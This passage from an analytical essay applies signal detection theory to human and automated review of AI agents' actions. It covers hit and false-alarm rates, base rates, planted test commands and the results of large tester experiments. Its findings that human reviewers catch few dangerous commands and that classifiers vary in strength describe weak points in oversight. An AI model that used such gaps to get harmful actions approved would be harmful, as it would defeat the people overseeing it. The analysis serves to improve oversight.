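Outside the range, even an informative test does not change the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients whose chest pain is so typical of heart disease that 90% of them have it. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98%, while a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would begin medical treatment at 76% anyway, so the result does not affect what they do. Tests help most when the probability is close to the point where the doctor would change her mind. The invoice is close to that point because its two defaults cost similar amounts, $26.00 and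 $29.70, so even the developer's poor judgement has some value there.

Manufacturers faced a similar decision about parts from suppliers. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming recommended inspecting every part if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and inspecting none otherwise. In the notation used here, this means inspecting when p > k/L, which is when an inspector who makes no mistakes improves on approve-all.

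Deming's rule also gives a reason not to compromise by checking half of the actions. If every action in a class has the same p, L, B and k, each review has the same expected gain or loss, so reviewing half of them yields half of the total. But as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) notes, the all-or-none rule holds only under certain conditions. Deming stressed that the production process must be stable. An agent's p can change whenever its model, instructions or tasks change, so occasional reviews may be worthwhile for detecting such changes.

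In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which several fallible people must all approve a project with organisations in which one approval is enough. Their comparison suggests a remedy for Elena's false alarms. Suppose a colleague is exactly as good as she is and makes mistakes independently of her. The results below again assume that one action in a thousand is bad and that L is 50 times B, and exclude the cost of the reviewers' time.

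| Rule | H | F | Gain per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena decides alone | 90% | 5% | −5B |
| The action runs only if both approve | 99% | 9.75% | −48B |
| The action runs if either approves | 81% | 0.25% | +38B |

Requiring both approvals catches more bad actions but nearly doubles the false alarms. Letting the colleague overturn Elena's rejections turns a harmful review into a useful one, and he would need to look at only about 51 actions in every thousand. This comparison assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is a strong assumption. If both of them see only the text of a command such as `make clean`, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second opinion will add much less.

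### Two rules from 2026

Bartolucci and Vivo derive their threshold for checking AI drafts by treating the hit rate as something the reviewer buys with time. After t minutes she has found an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−κt), where κ measures her skill. If a minute of her time is worth θ, she chooses t to minimise

θt + pLe^(−κt)

A reviewer is most likely to find a problem in the first minutes of checking, so if starting isn't worthwhile, continuing isn't either. At the start, checking reduces the expected loss by κpL per minute and costs θ per minute, so she should check only if p > θ/(κL). Suppose she needs two minutes on average to find a problem that would cost $200. If her time is worth $1.50 a minute, she should check anything with a risk above 1.5%. If a busy queue doubles the value of her time, the threshold rises to 3%.

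Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives nearly the same rule from Koopman's 1940s theory of search. In his main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

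Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer responds to the error rate. When he gave it the true rate, it checked either everything or almost nothing, switching between the two near the break-even point. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, but it shows that a reviewer can apply the break-even rule correctly and still do badly because of a wrong estimate of p.

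Neither model includes false alarms, which is equivalent to setting F to zero. That may be reasonable for drafts, where a reviewer who suspects an error can look up the right figure, but at an approval step it overstates the value of review. If the reviewer's time were free, both thresholds would fall to zero and every action would be worth checking by either model, including those on which Elena's review loses money.

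Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, starts from the error that remains after review. Software reads a field from a document, such as an amount or an account number, and gets it right with probability q. Accepting the field unchecked costs (1 − q)L on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus rL for the chance r that the field is still wrong afterwards. Review is therefore worthwhile only if

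q < 1 − r − c/L

At an approval step, 1 − q is p and c is k, so the rule becomes p > r + k/L. It looks simpler than the break-even condition because it has no H or F, but both are inside r:

r = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F × B/L

The first term covers the bad actions the reviewer misses. The second covers the good ones she stops, with B/L converting each into an equivalent fraction of a miss. Substituting this expression into the rule yields the gain over approve-all, so the rule is correct at any single base rate, provided that r includes the harm the review does. Lonkar acknowledges that in practice the model may need to account for errors introduced during review.

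An organisation runs into trouble if it measures r once and keeps using it, because r changes with p. Suppose it measures Elena's residual error on a class of actions where 5% are bad. Suppose also that L is 100 times B and her time costs nothing.

| Base rate p | True r | Does review beat approve-all? | Answer with r fixed at 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 0.15% | Yes | Yes |
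| 0.1% | 0.06% | Yes | No |
| 0.05% | 0.055% | No | No |

With r fixed, the organisation would stop reviewing once p fell below 0.55%, although the true break-even point is about a tenth of that. At low base rates, r consists mostly of false alarms and hardly falls any further, so p eventually drops below r. Lonkar's rule also compares review only with accepting everything, so it would recommend that the developer review branch deletions because review costs $4.05 and accepting them costs $10, even though blocking them costs $1.90.

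*READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether companies' agents are reliable enough to deploy, also describes the reviewer with one number, an assumed success rate for human review. With that rate set at 80%, no policy that deployed an agent was more than 77.5% reliable. The assumed rate, rather than the agents' capability, determined how much of the reliability range the policies could reach. If success means a correct verdict, the rate is the reviewer's accuracy, which changes with the base rate, as Omar's did.

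Measuring H and F separately avoids this problem, but treating them as fixed creates a smaller one. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many medical tests give a score, and that the best cutoff depends on how common the disease is. Thresholds calculated from one fixed pair of rates therefore make the range where testing is worthwhile look too narrow. For example, at a base rate of one in a thousand, Elena's review loses money with her present criterion but makes money with a higher one.

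## Where the reviewer should draw the line

Elena's review lost money at a base rate of one in a thousand because her criterion was too low for such rare bad actions. She rejected any action whose evidence was at least 1.7 times as probable under a bad action as under a good one. With L at 50 times B, she should have rejected only actions with a ratio of at least 20.

### Deriving the best criterion

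Suppose an action arouses a level of suspicion s. Write f_bad(s) and f_good(s) for the heights of the two distributions at that level. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the action is bad are

P(bad | s) / P(good | s) = p f_bad(s) / [(1 − p) f_good(s)]

Approving the action loses L if it is bad, and rejecting it loses B if it is good. The reviewer should therefore reject when

P(bad | s) × L > P(good | s) × B

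Dividing both sides by P(good | s) × L and substituting the odds gives

f_bad(s) / f_good(s) > (1 − p)B / (pL) = β*

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and β* is the smallest ratio that justifies a rejection. The cost of the review, k, does not appear because the reviewer has already incurred it before she decides. Landy reaches the same rule by comparing expected gains, and notes that the argument does not require normal distributions or equal variances.

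The best criterion corresponds to the point on the ROC curve where the slope is β*. If the reviewer raises her criterion by a small amount dx, her hit rate falls by f_bad(x)dx and her false-alarm rate by f_good(x)dx. The slope of the curve is the ratio of these two changes, which is β. All pairs of rates with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with slope β*, and a higher line means a smaller loss. The best point is where the curve touches the highest line that it reaches, and the curve and the line have the same slope there. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) states this result for people who work with alarms and alerts.

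Under equal variances ln β = d'x, so the best criterion and its two rates are

x* = ln β* / d'

H = Φ(d'/2 − ln β*/d')

F = Φ(−d'/2 − ln β*/d')

For Elena, ln 20 is 3.0 and d' is 2.9, which puts x* at about 1.0. Her actual criterion was 0.18.

The effects of the base rate and the costs on the best criterion add, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes, since ln β* = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(B/L). Both terms are divided by d' in the criterion. Each unit of a weaker reviewer's suspicion carries less information, so she has to move her criterion further when the base rate changes. A tenfold fall in the odds of a bad action should raise the criterion by 2.3 units for a reviewer with d' = 1, but by only 0.77 for one with d' = 3.

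### One reviewer at three base rates

In every row of the table, L is $1,000, B is $10, k is zero and the criterion is x*. The gain is the saving per action compared with the cheaper of approve-all and block-all.

| p | d' | β* | x* | H | F | Approve-all | Block-all | Gain | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 99.8% | 97.2% | $100.00 | $9.00 | $0.07 | 2.6% |
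| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 69.5% | 31.2% | $10.00 | $9.90 | $3.76 | 68.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.99 | 2.30 | 3.6% | 0.3% | $1.00 | $9.99 | $0.01 | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 9.99 | 0.77 | 76.8% | 1.2% | $1.00 | $9.99 | $0.65 | 98.8% |

A reviewer with d' = 1 adds $3.76 of value per action when the base rate is 1%, but almost nothing when it is 10% or 0.1%. If her time costs $1.50 a minute, the gain pays for two and a half minutes of review at a base rate of 1%, three seconds at 10%, and less than half a second at 0.1%.

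Any reviewer's gain over the better default peaks where the two defaults, approve-all and block-all, have the same expected cost. If her criterion stays fixed as p rises, she meets more bad actions to stop and fewer good ones to stop by mistake, so her gain over approve-all grows and her gain over block-all shrinks. The value of her review is the smaller of these gains, so it is highest where they are equal, which is where the defaults have the same expected cost. With these costs, that happens at p = 10/1,010, or 0.99%. Far from that point, one default has a much lower expected cost than the other, so only strong evidence would justify departing from it, and a reviewer with d' = 1 seldom sees evidence that strong.

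Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and the reviewer leaves her criterion at the midpoint, x = 0, which was almost exactly right at 1%. Her hit rate is 69%, compared with 3.6% at the best criterion for the lower base rate. Per thousand actions, she stops 0.66 more bad ones, saving $656, but she also stops 306 more good ones, at a cost of $3,057. Relative to approving everything unread, her review now loses $2.39 per action, whereas the best criterion would gain one cent.

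At this base rate, higher sensitivity helps much more than any adjustment of the criterion. The best possible gain rises from one cent at d' = 1 to 28 cents at d' = 2 and 65 cents at d' = 3, compared with a dollar for a perfect reviewer. A reviewer with d' = 3 would still gain 27 cents even if she left her criterion at the midpoint.

### When the costs change

Rare bad actions do not always require a high criterion. If L in the example were $10,000 instead of $1,000, β* at a base rate of 0.1% would be 1.0, and the reviewer with d' = 1 should stop 31% of good actions to catch 69% of the bad ones. Landy describes a similar conflict for airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but for whom missing one would be disastrous. The rarity of bombs raises the optimal criterion and the harm from a miss lowers it, so the balance depends on whether the ratio of harmless bags to bombs is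 larger than the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm.

β* can vary widely within one job. For the three actions priced earlier, it is 25 for reading a source file, 1.1 for paying the invoice and 0.19 for deleting branches on the shared server. The developer, with d' = 1, used a criterion of −0.5 for all three. Moving it to 0.13 for invoices would raise the value of each review from $2.49 to $4.40. For branch deletions, her best criterion is −1.66, at which she would reject 88% of the good deletions and each review would save eight cents compared with blocking them all. Each review costs $1.50 of her time, so reviewing deletions isn't worthwhile at any criterion.

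Costs often vary within a class too. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, show that equal increases and decreases in the cost of a false alarm, B, move the best criterion, x*, by unequal amounts. For a reviewer with d' = 1, x* drops by 0.69 if B falls from $10 to $5, but rises by only 0.41 if B rises to $15. Suppose half the false alarms cost $5 and half cost $15, and she cannot tell which kind she is facing. She should use the average cost, $10, because her expected loss depends only on the average. If she averaged the two criteria instead, her criterion would be 0.14 too low.

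The mix of safe and dangerous actions in a test set can by itself make β* extreme. In Turan's lowest-cost policy, an automated guard scored each action's risk and escalated almost everything to a person. That result depends as much on the mix of test actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous, as on the 50-to-1 cost ratio. Escalating a dangerous action saved, on average, about 21 times the cost of a needless escalation, so β* was about 0.024. The guard should therefore have escalated even an action whose evidence was 40 times more typical of safe actions than of dangerous ones. If 1% of the actions had been dangerous, with the same costs, β* would have been 4.6 and the guard should have escalated only when the evidence pointed clearly towards danger.

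By the formula for x*, a better detector should have a less extreme criterion at the same β*. Turan's comparison of two scoring models agrees with this. With Anthropic's smaller Haiku model, the policy with the lowest loss escalated every action. With the stronger Sonnet model, the guard could let the few lowest-scoring actions run. However, the difference between the models was small and came from a single run of each.

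### Approving almost everything

If 0.1% of actions are bad, a reviewer with d' = 1 should approve 99.7% of all actions, and even one with d' = 3 should approve 98.8%. A manager who saw either figure might conclude that nobody was reading the requests. Checking the rejections would not reassure the manager, because only about one in 72 of the weaker reviewer's rejections would stop a bad action. Each rejection would still be correct given what the reviewer knew, because a 1% chance of a $1,000 loss is enough to justify a $10 delay.

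Anthropic makes this kind of inference about Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts. It accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. Suppose that one action in 401 is bad and L is 100 times B, so that β* is 4. Two reviewers who both follow the rule exactly would then have these records.

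| d' | Best criterion | Share approved | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 97.0% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 97.3% | 85% |

The two reviewers have almost identical approval rates, though one catches more than four times as many bad actions as the other. Someone who approved 97% of prompts at random would have the same approval rate and catch 3% of bad actions. When bad actions are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often the reviewer stops good ones.

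Anthropic's better evidence is its separate experiment, in which testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. That is lower than either reviewer's hit rate in the table, even though the planted commands were clearly dangerous and should have been easier than average for a careful reader to catch. But the hit rate could be low because the testers read carelessly, or because they read carefully with a criterion suited to an environment where nearly every prompt is harmless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance on an AI assistant as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. By that definition, nobody can identify over-reliance from an approval rate without an estimate of β*.

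The reviewer with d' = 1 is right to approve 99.7% of actions, but her review saves one cent per action before subtracting the cost of her time. If an organisation finds that approving nearly every action is the right policy, urging her to be more vigilant will probably make matters worse. The organisation could instead give her better information or have her review a narrower class of actions with a higher base rate.

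### How much a misplaced criterion costs

Nobody knows p, L and B exactly, and people tend to shift their criterion less than the formula requires, so the loss in expected value from missing x* matters a good deal. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) argues that this loss is usually small. The paper calls this the problem of flat maxima, which researchers had already rediscovered "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". It was concerned with experiments that pay people for correct answers, where participants have little reason to find the best criterion if a large departure from it hardly changes their earnings.

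In a detection task with symmetric payoffs, they found that a criterion one standard deviation from the best cost only about 10% of expected earnings, whatever the participant's sensitivity. The reason is that at the best criterion the reviewer is indifferent. An action exactly at x* is equally costly to approve or reject, so getting it wrong loses nothing, and getting its near neighbours wrong loses little. For a small error δ in the criterion, the extra loss per action is approximately

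½ d' × pL × f_bad(x*) × δ²

Because the error enters as a square, halving it removes about three-quarters of the loss.

A 10% loss is less reassuring when the question is whether to have a reviewer at all. If signals occur on half of the trials and each correct answer earns one unit, a participant with d' = 1 earns 0.69 per trial with the best criterion and 0.62 with one that is a standard deviation off, a fall of 10%. But she would earn 0.50 by giving the same answer every time, so her judgement adds 0.19 with the best criterion and 0.12 with the other, a fall of more than a third. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognise that guessing sets such a floor, and that lopsided odds or payoffs usually raise it, which further reduces the reward for paying attention.

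The next table applies this to the earlier example, with L at $1,000 and B at $10. Each entry is the gain per action over the cheaper default.

| Criterion compared with x* | p = 1%, d' = 1 | p = 0.1%, d' = 1 | p = 0.1%, d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 too low | $0.59 | −$1.53 | −$2.95 |
| 1 too low | $2.36 | −$0.15 | −$0.07 |
| 0.5 too low | $3.35 | −$0.01 | $0.51 |
| Exactly right | $3.76 | $0.01 | $0.65 |
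| 0.5 too high | $3.35 | $0.01 | $0.56 |
| 1 too high | $2.35 | $0.00 | $0.39 |
| 2 too high | $0.52 | $0.00 | $0.10 |

At a base rate of 1%, the expected value is flat near its maximum, as von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe. Setting the criterion half a unit too high or too low loses 11% of the gain from review, and even a two-unit error leaves review slightly better than no review. At 0.1%, a criterion that is too low does more harm than one that is too high. Setting it too high moves the reviewer towards approve-all, which is nearly optimal anyway, so she can lose no more than the gain from her review. Setting it too low moves her towards block-all, which has ten times the expected loss of approve-all. A criterion one unit too low makes even the reviewer with d' = 3 worse than no review.

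An organisation that is unsure of its numbers should err towards the default with the lower expected loss. That means approving when in doubt if bad actions are rare and moderately harmful, but blocking when in doubt for branch deletions, where block-all has the lower expected loss and setting the criterion too low can do little harm.

A reviewer who misestimates p will misplace her criterion. If one action in a hundred is bad but a reviewer with d' = 1 believes it is one in fifty, she sets her criterion 0.7 too low and her gain falls from $3.76 to $2.99. If she believes it is one in ten, she gains only 26 cents. Misjudging the ratio of L to B by the same factors would reduce her gain just as much. A reviewer with d' = 3 who made the same errors would misplace her criterion by only a third as much, because her evidence is stronger and her decisions depend less on her mistaken belief.

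A reviewer can also have the right criterion on average but be strict in one hour and lax in the next. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculate that enough variation in the criterion to reduce a measured d' from 2.0 to 1.4 would cost a participant less than 10% of expected earnings, and conclude that experiments offer little incentive to be consistent. At an approval step, the incentive depends on the base rate. If the criterion of a reviewer with d' = 1 varies around x* with a standard deviation of one unit, her gain at p = 1% falls from $3.76 to $2.70. At p = 0.1%, her one-cent gain becomes a 14-cent loss, because the harm from her strict spells outweighs the benefit of her lax ones.

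### When suspicion varies more among bad actions

Everything since the formula for x* has assumed equal variances, although suspicion probably varies more among bad actions than among good ones. The rule for β* still holds when the variances differ, but it may no longer lead to a single cutoff. When the distribution for bad actions is wider, its curve is higher at both extremes, so very low suspicion is also evidence of a bad action. Landy shows that the reviewer then does best with two cutoffs, rejecting actions above the upper one and below the lower one.

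This example shows how using only one cutoff can go wrong. Suspicion is scaled so that good actions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad actions average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. L is still $1,000 and B is still $10, and one action in 51 is bad, so β* is 0.5. The likelihood ratio equals 0.5 at two levels of suspicion, −1 and +⅓.

| Policy | Loss per action |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | $19.61 |
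| Block everything | $9.80 |
| Reject above +⅓ | $10.87 |
| Reject above +⅓ and below −1 | $9.31 |

The reviewer who rejects everything above +⅓ has put her cutoff where the likelihood ratio equals β*, as the formula requires. She still does worse than a ban, because she approves the actions that look most harmless, which in this example are disproportionately bad. No other single cutoff would beat the ban either.

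Rejecting a command for looking too innocent makes sense if attackers take care to disguise bad actions as routine, though it may seem odd. It is doubtful that real reviewers ever face such a pattern, which would appear on an ROC curve as a "hook", a stretch where the curve falls below the chance line. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating the ratings of doctors who read medical images, reports earlier work that found no hooks in curves fitted to reliable data. It argues that a meaningful measure of suspicion should rise whenever the likelihood ratio does, which rules hooks out. A reviewer who had learned that certain commands look too innocent would find them suspicious. One fitted curve in *Combining unequal variance signal detection theory with the health belief model*, a paper on treatment decisions for people with tinnitus, does lie partly below the chance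 line, but only after the researchers filled in missing data.

Smaller differences in variance are common. If z(H) plotted against z(F) gives a straight line, its slope is the standard deviation for good actions divided by the standard deviation for bad actions. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* measured such slopes for 35 people on two kinds of visual trial. The slope averaged 0.87 on the first kind, where the signal varied more than the noise, and 1.11 on the second, where it varied less. A model with unequal variances fitted significantly better than one with equal variances for 17 people on the first kind and 12 on the second.

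Even a difference of that size matters when β* is extreme. Suppose suspicion of bad actions has a standard deviation of 1.15 (a slope of 0.87) and the average difference between bad and good is still 1. The lowest likelihood ratio the reviewer can see is 0.18. At a base rate of 10%, β* is 0.09, so no action could look safe enough to approve, and the seven-cent gain disappears. At a base rate of 0.1%, the wider spread helps her because more bad actions are blatant. Her best gain more than triples, from 1 cent to about 3.5 cents, and with a standard deviation of 2 it would reach about 17 cents. For rare bad actions, the value of review depends on the far tail of the suspicion distribution, which has the fewest cases to estimate it from.

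### When the evidence comes in only a few grades

The normal model also assumes that a reviewer who waits long enough will see evidence of any strength. Therefore x* always exists, however large β* becomes, and a well-placed criterion always has some value before accounting for her time. A reviewer who sees only a command's text may not have such finely graded evidence. Landy describes threshold models, in which the observer is in either a "detect" or a "no-detect" state and has no access to anything in between.

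Suppose a reviewer's only cue is whether a command includes an option that overrides a safety check. The option appears in 60% of bad commands and 10% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is 6 when she sees the option and 0.44 when she does not, so her ROC curve consists of two straight lines. They meet at H = 60% and F = 10%, where she rejects every command with the option and approves the rest. If someone tells her to be stricter or more lenient, she can only start rejecting some commands without the option or approving some with it. She has to choose these at random because the commands within each group look alike to her.

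Expected loss changes linearly along each straight line, so her best policy is always at an endpoint, which means approving everything, blocking everything or following the cue. With L at 100 times B, following the cue is best only when between 0.17% and 2.2% of actions are bad. At a base rate of 1%, it gains $4.91 per action, more than the reviewer with d' = 1 could gain. At 0.1%, β* is 10 but her strongest evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, so following the cue would lose 40 cents per action and no criterion would give a gain.

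Her hit and false-alarm rates alone would not reveal this limit. Rates of 60% and 10% give a sensitivity (d') of 1.5, and the normal model predicts that a higher criterion would earn 12 cents per action at a base rate of 0.1%. That prediction is wrong because she has no higher criterion to adopt. She needs a second cue. If another warning sign also appeared in 60% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, independently of the first within each group, the two together would have a likelihood ratio of 36. If she rejected only the actions that showed both signs, she would catch 36% of bad actions, stop 1% of good ones and gain 26 cents per action.

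## Measuring how well a reviewer tells bad actions from good ones

The calculations so far have treated H and F as known, but an organisation has to measure both rates for its own reviewers. Its existing log of what they approved and rejected is not enough to do this.

### What an approval log leaves out

The log gives only the rejection rate, pH + (1 − p)F, where p is the share of actions that are bad, and H and F are the shares of bad and good actions that reviewers reject. This one number depends on three unknowns. Suppose reviewers reject 3% of actions and 3% of actions are bad. They may be rejecting exactly the bad ones, or approving every bad one and rejecting 3.1% of the good ones.

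If other evidence shows that bad actions are rare, we can estimate F well from the log, but not H. For example, with a rejection rate of 3% and a base rate of 0.1%, F must be between 2.9% and 3.0%, but H could be anything from 0% to 100%, so d' is also unknown.

Investigating the rejected actions would reveal the hits, but the misses are among the approved actions. If 0.1% of actions are bad and reviewers catch half of them, about one approved action in 2,000 is a miss. Someone would have to investigate about 100,000 approved actions to find 50 misses. People would soon notice a deleted database without an investigation, but they may not notice a leaked password.

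We can't measure reviewers' hit rate on known bad actions that reviewers helped to choose. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, which came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. We can't use this set to estimate how often employees catch such actions, because every action that entered it through a denial is a hit by construction.

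Logs also record behaviour that may indicate careful review. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank's agent should count as human-approved only if its log shows that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject its proposals. These signs can identify a reviewer who approves everything within half a second, but they can't show that a slower reviewer recognises bad actions. An experienced developer may also need only a second to recognise a routine command. Knowing about the risks doesn't guarantee careful review either. In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, those who were aware of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't.

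### Planted test actions

The remedy is to mix in actions whose status is known. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically injecting proposals that are materially incorrect but harmless, and intercepting them so that nothing happens if a reviewer approves one. The share that reviewers reject estimates H. Genuine actions can be used to estimate F as long as bad ones are much rarer than rejections, because nearly every rejection is then a false alarm.

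An F measured on genuine actions mostly reflects routine ones, which are easy to approve. Reviewers may stop harmless deletions far more often, as players of the browser game did. The test set should therefore include good actions that look alarming. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* similarly recommends that tests of people who check AI-written text include statements that are surprising but true, because a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion.

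A hit can be accidental, because a reviewer who distrusts everything will reject some bad actions for no good reason. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether each AI auditor that rejected a faulty recommendation also named the criterion that the recommendation violated. An approval step could make the same check by asking reviewers to give a reason for each rejection.

Planted actions should resemble the bad actions that the agent really proposes, and an organisation's own incidents are a good source of examples. Asking the agent to produce the planted actions may not work. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a model told to state a falsehood refused all five times, and sometimes revealed the test by explaining why. The test's software now inserts the errors after the model has replied.

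Frequent tests can also change how the reviewer judges actions. If one prompt in 50 is a planted bad action and one genuine action in 1,000 is bad, she sees about 21 times as many bad actions as she would without the tests. If she notices, she has good reason to lower her criterion, which would make the measured H higher than her usual H. Testing less often reduces this problem but takes longer to give a result.

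### From counts to d' and a criterion

The formulas given earlier turn the two rates into d' and a criterion, but they fail when a reviewer catches every planted action or raises no false alarms, because z(H) or z(F) is then infinite. The log-linear correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes from a 1995 paper by Hautus, avoids this by adding a half to each count and one to each total:

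H = (hits + 0.5) / (bad actions + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (good actions + 1)

Suppose a reviewer catches all 10 planted bad actions and rejects 3 of 100 good ones. The corrected rates are 95.5% and 3.5%, which give a d' of 3.5 and a criterion of 0.06. If she had caught 50 of 50, with the same false alarms, her d' would be 4.2. When a reviewer catches every planted action, d' depends partly on how many were planted, so the counts should be reported with it.

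The number of planted bad actions usually limits the precision of the d' estimate. In the table, the reviewer catches half of the planted actions and rejects 30 of 1,000 good ones, so her estimated d' is 1.9 in every row.

| Planted bad actions | 95% interval for H | 95% interval for d' |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 1.7 to 2.1 |

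It takes a long run of successes to show that a reviewer has a very high hit rate. If she catches all n planted actions, we can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below τ when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ). She must catch 29 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 10%, and 59 to show fewer than 5%. Catching five in a row shows only that she misses fewer than 45%.

At 100 prompts a day, with one test in every 50 prompts, one reviewer would need 50 working days to see 100 planted actions, and a team of twenty would need two and a half. But pooling a team's results can make its members look less able than they are. Suppose two reviewers each have a d' of 2, one with a criterion of −1 and the other with a criterion of +1. Their average rates are H = 74% and F = 26%, which give a d' of only 1.3. When there are enough tests per person, calculating each reviewer's d' first and then averaging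 them is better.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest experiment with planted agent actions in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they understood to be a coding study, in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

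The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's did not change with session length.

The 95% confidence interval for the testers' hit rate is 11.6% to 15.8% (Wilson method), so the sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the low average. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the average doesn't show how detection varied between testers. Every tester may have had about a 14% chance of noticing, or one in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, an organisation could greatly improve its reviews by finding the careful readers. Showing each tester several planted commands would have identified them.

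Because each person was tested only once, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers at different points rather than the same people as they tired. Those who got through 50 prompts before the test may have been quicker to approve from the start.

Even if the decline is real, the hit rate alone is not enough to identify its cause. If F was 3% throughout, then d' fell from 0.9 to 0.2, and the testers became much worse at telling bad commands from good ones. If d' instead stayed at 0.8, then F fell from about 4% to under 1%, and the testers only became more reluctant to reject. Anthropic could have distinguished between these explanations by reporting how many ordinary prompts the testers rejected early and late in their sessions.

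### What the missing false-alarm rate would change

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the experiment is not enough to calculate d' or to tell whether their review was worth having. As an illustration, the 3% rejection rate from ordinary use of Claude Code can be used in place of the missing rate, since nearly all of those rejections are false alarms if few of the prompts are for bad actions.

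With H = 13.6% and F = 3%, d' is about 0.8 and H/F is about 4.5. If one action in a thousand is bad, a free review is better than approving every action only if L is more than about 220 times B. The table shows how these values depend on the borrowed rate.

| Assumed F | d' | Criterion x | H/F | Free review beats approve-all if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 74B |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 220B |
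| 7% | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 515B |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 736B |
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 999B |

L is 100 times B for the branch deletion priced earlier and 87 times B for the invoice. Nobody reported the testers' F, but if one in a thousand of either action were bad, free review by the testers would be worthwhile at F = 1% and would do net harm at F = 3%.

The 3% is also a doubtful substitute. It comes from people working on their own projects, who may reject a safe command because they want the agent to do something else. Testers without such preferences might reject fewer safe commands. The table includes a row for 7% because Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode put the acceptance rate at 93% instead of 97%.

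Even when the review passes the test, it gains very little. If F is 3% and L is 300 times B, the gain is about 1% of B per action. When B is $2, that is two cents, which pays for less than one second of a reviewer's time at $1.50 a minute.

The 13.6% may be too high or too low for ordinary work. The testers did not know the code and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less able to spot a dangerous command, and less concerned about it, than a developer in her own project. Some may have thought that nothing in a test environment could be harmed, which would make approving sensible. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches, can be much harder to see. The testers' skill is also uncertain, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers but the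 caption to Anthropic's chart of the results calls them "paid developers".

Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and its choice of commands affects both hit rates. Auto mode did far worse in the study by Wu and colleagues that gave the `make clean` example, which paired tasks containing a harmful command with harmless twins. It blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the twins, which is a d' of zero. None of the four other automated approvers tested blocked the harmful commands more often than the twins. So neither the 89% nor the 13.6% can be treated as a general hit rate for agents' bad actions.

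### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes to mean that they scrutinise plans more often. This may well be true, since a plan in plain language is easier to judge than a shell command. But plans and prompts may also differ in their base rates and in the criterion users apply.

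The base rate is probably higher for plans, because a user can find a plan unsuitable even if it isn't dangerous. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend that tools let users distinguish refusing a single action from ruling out a whole approach. Someone who rejects a plan is usually ruling out the approach, so the two rejection rates measure answers to different questions.

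The best criterion is probably lower for plans too. Rejecting a good plan wastes little time, since the agent has not started work and only has to write another, while accepting an unsuitable plan can waste an hour.

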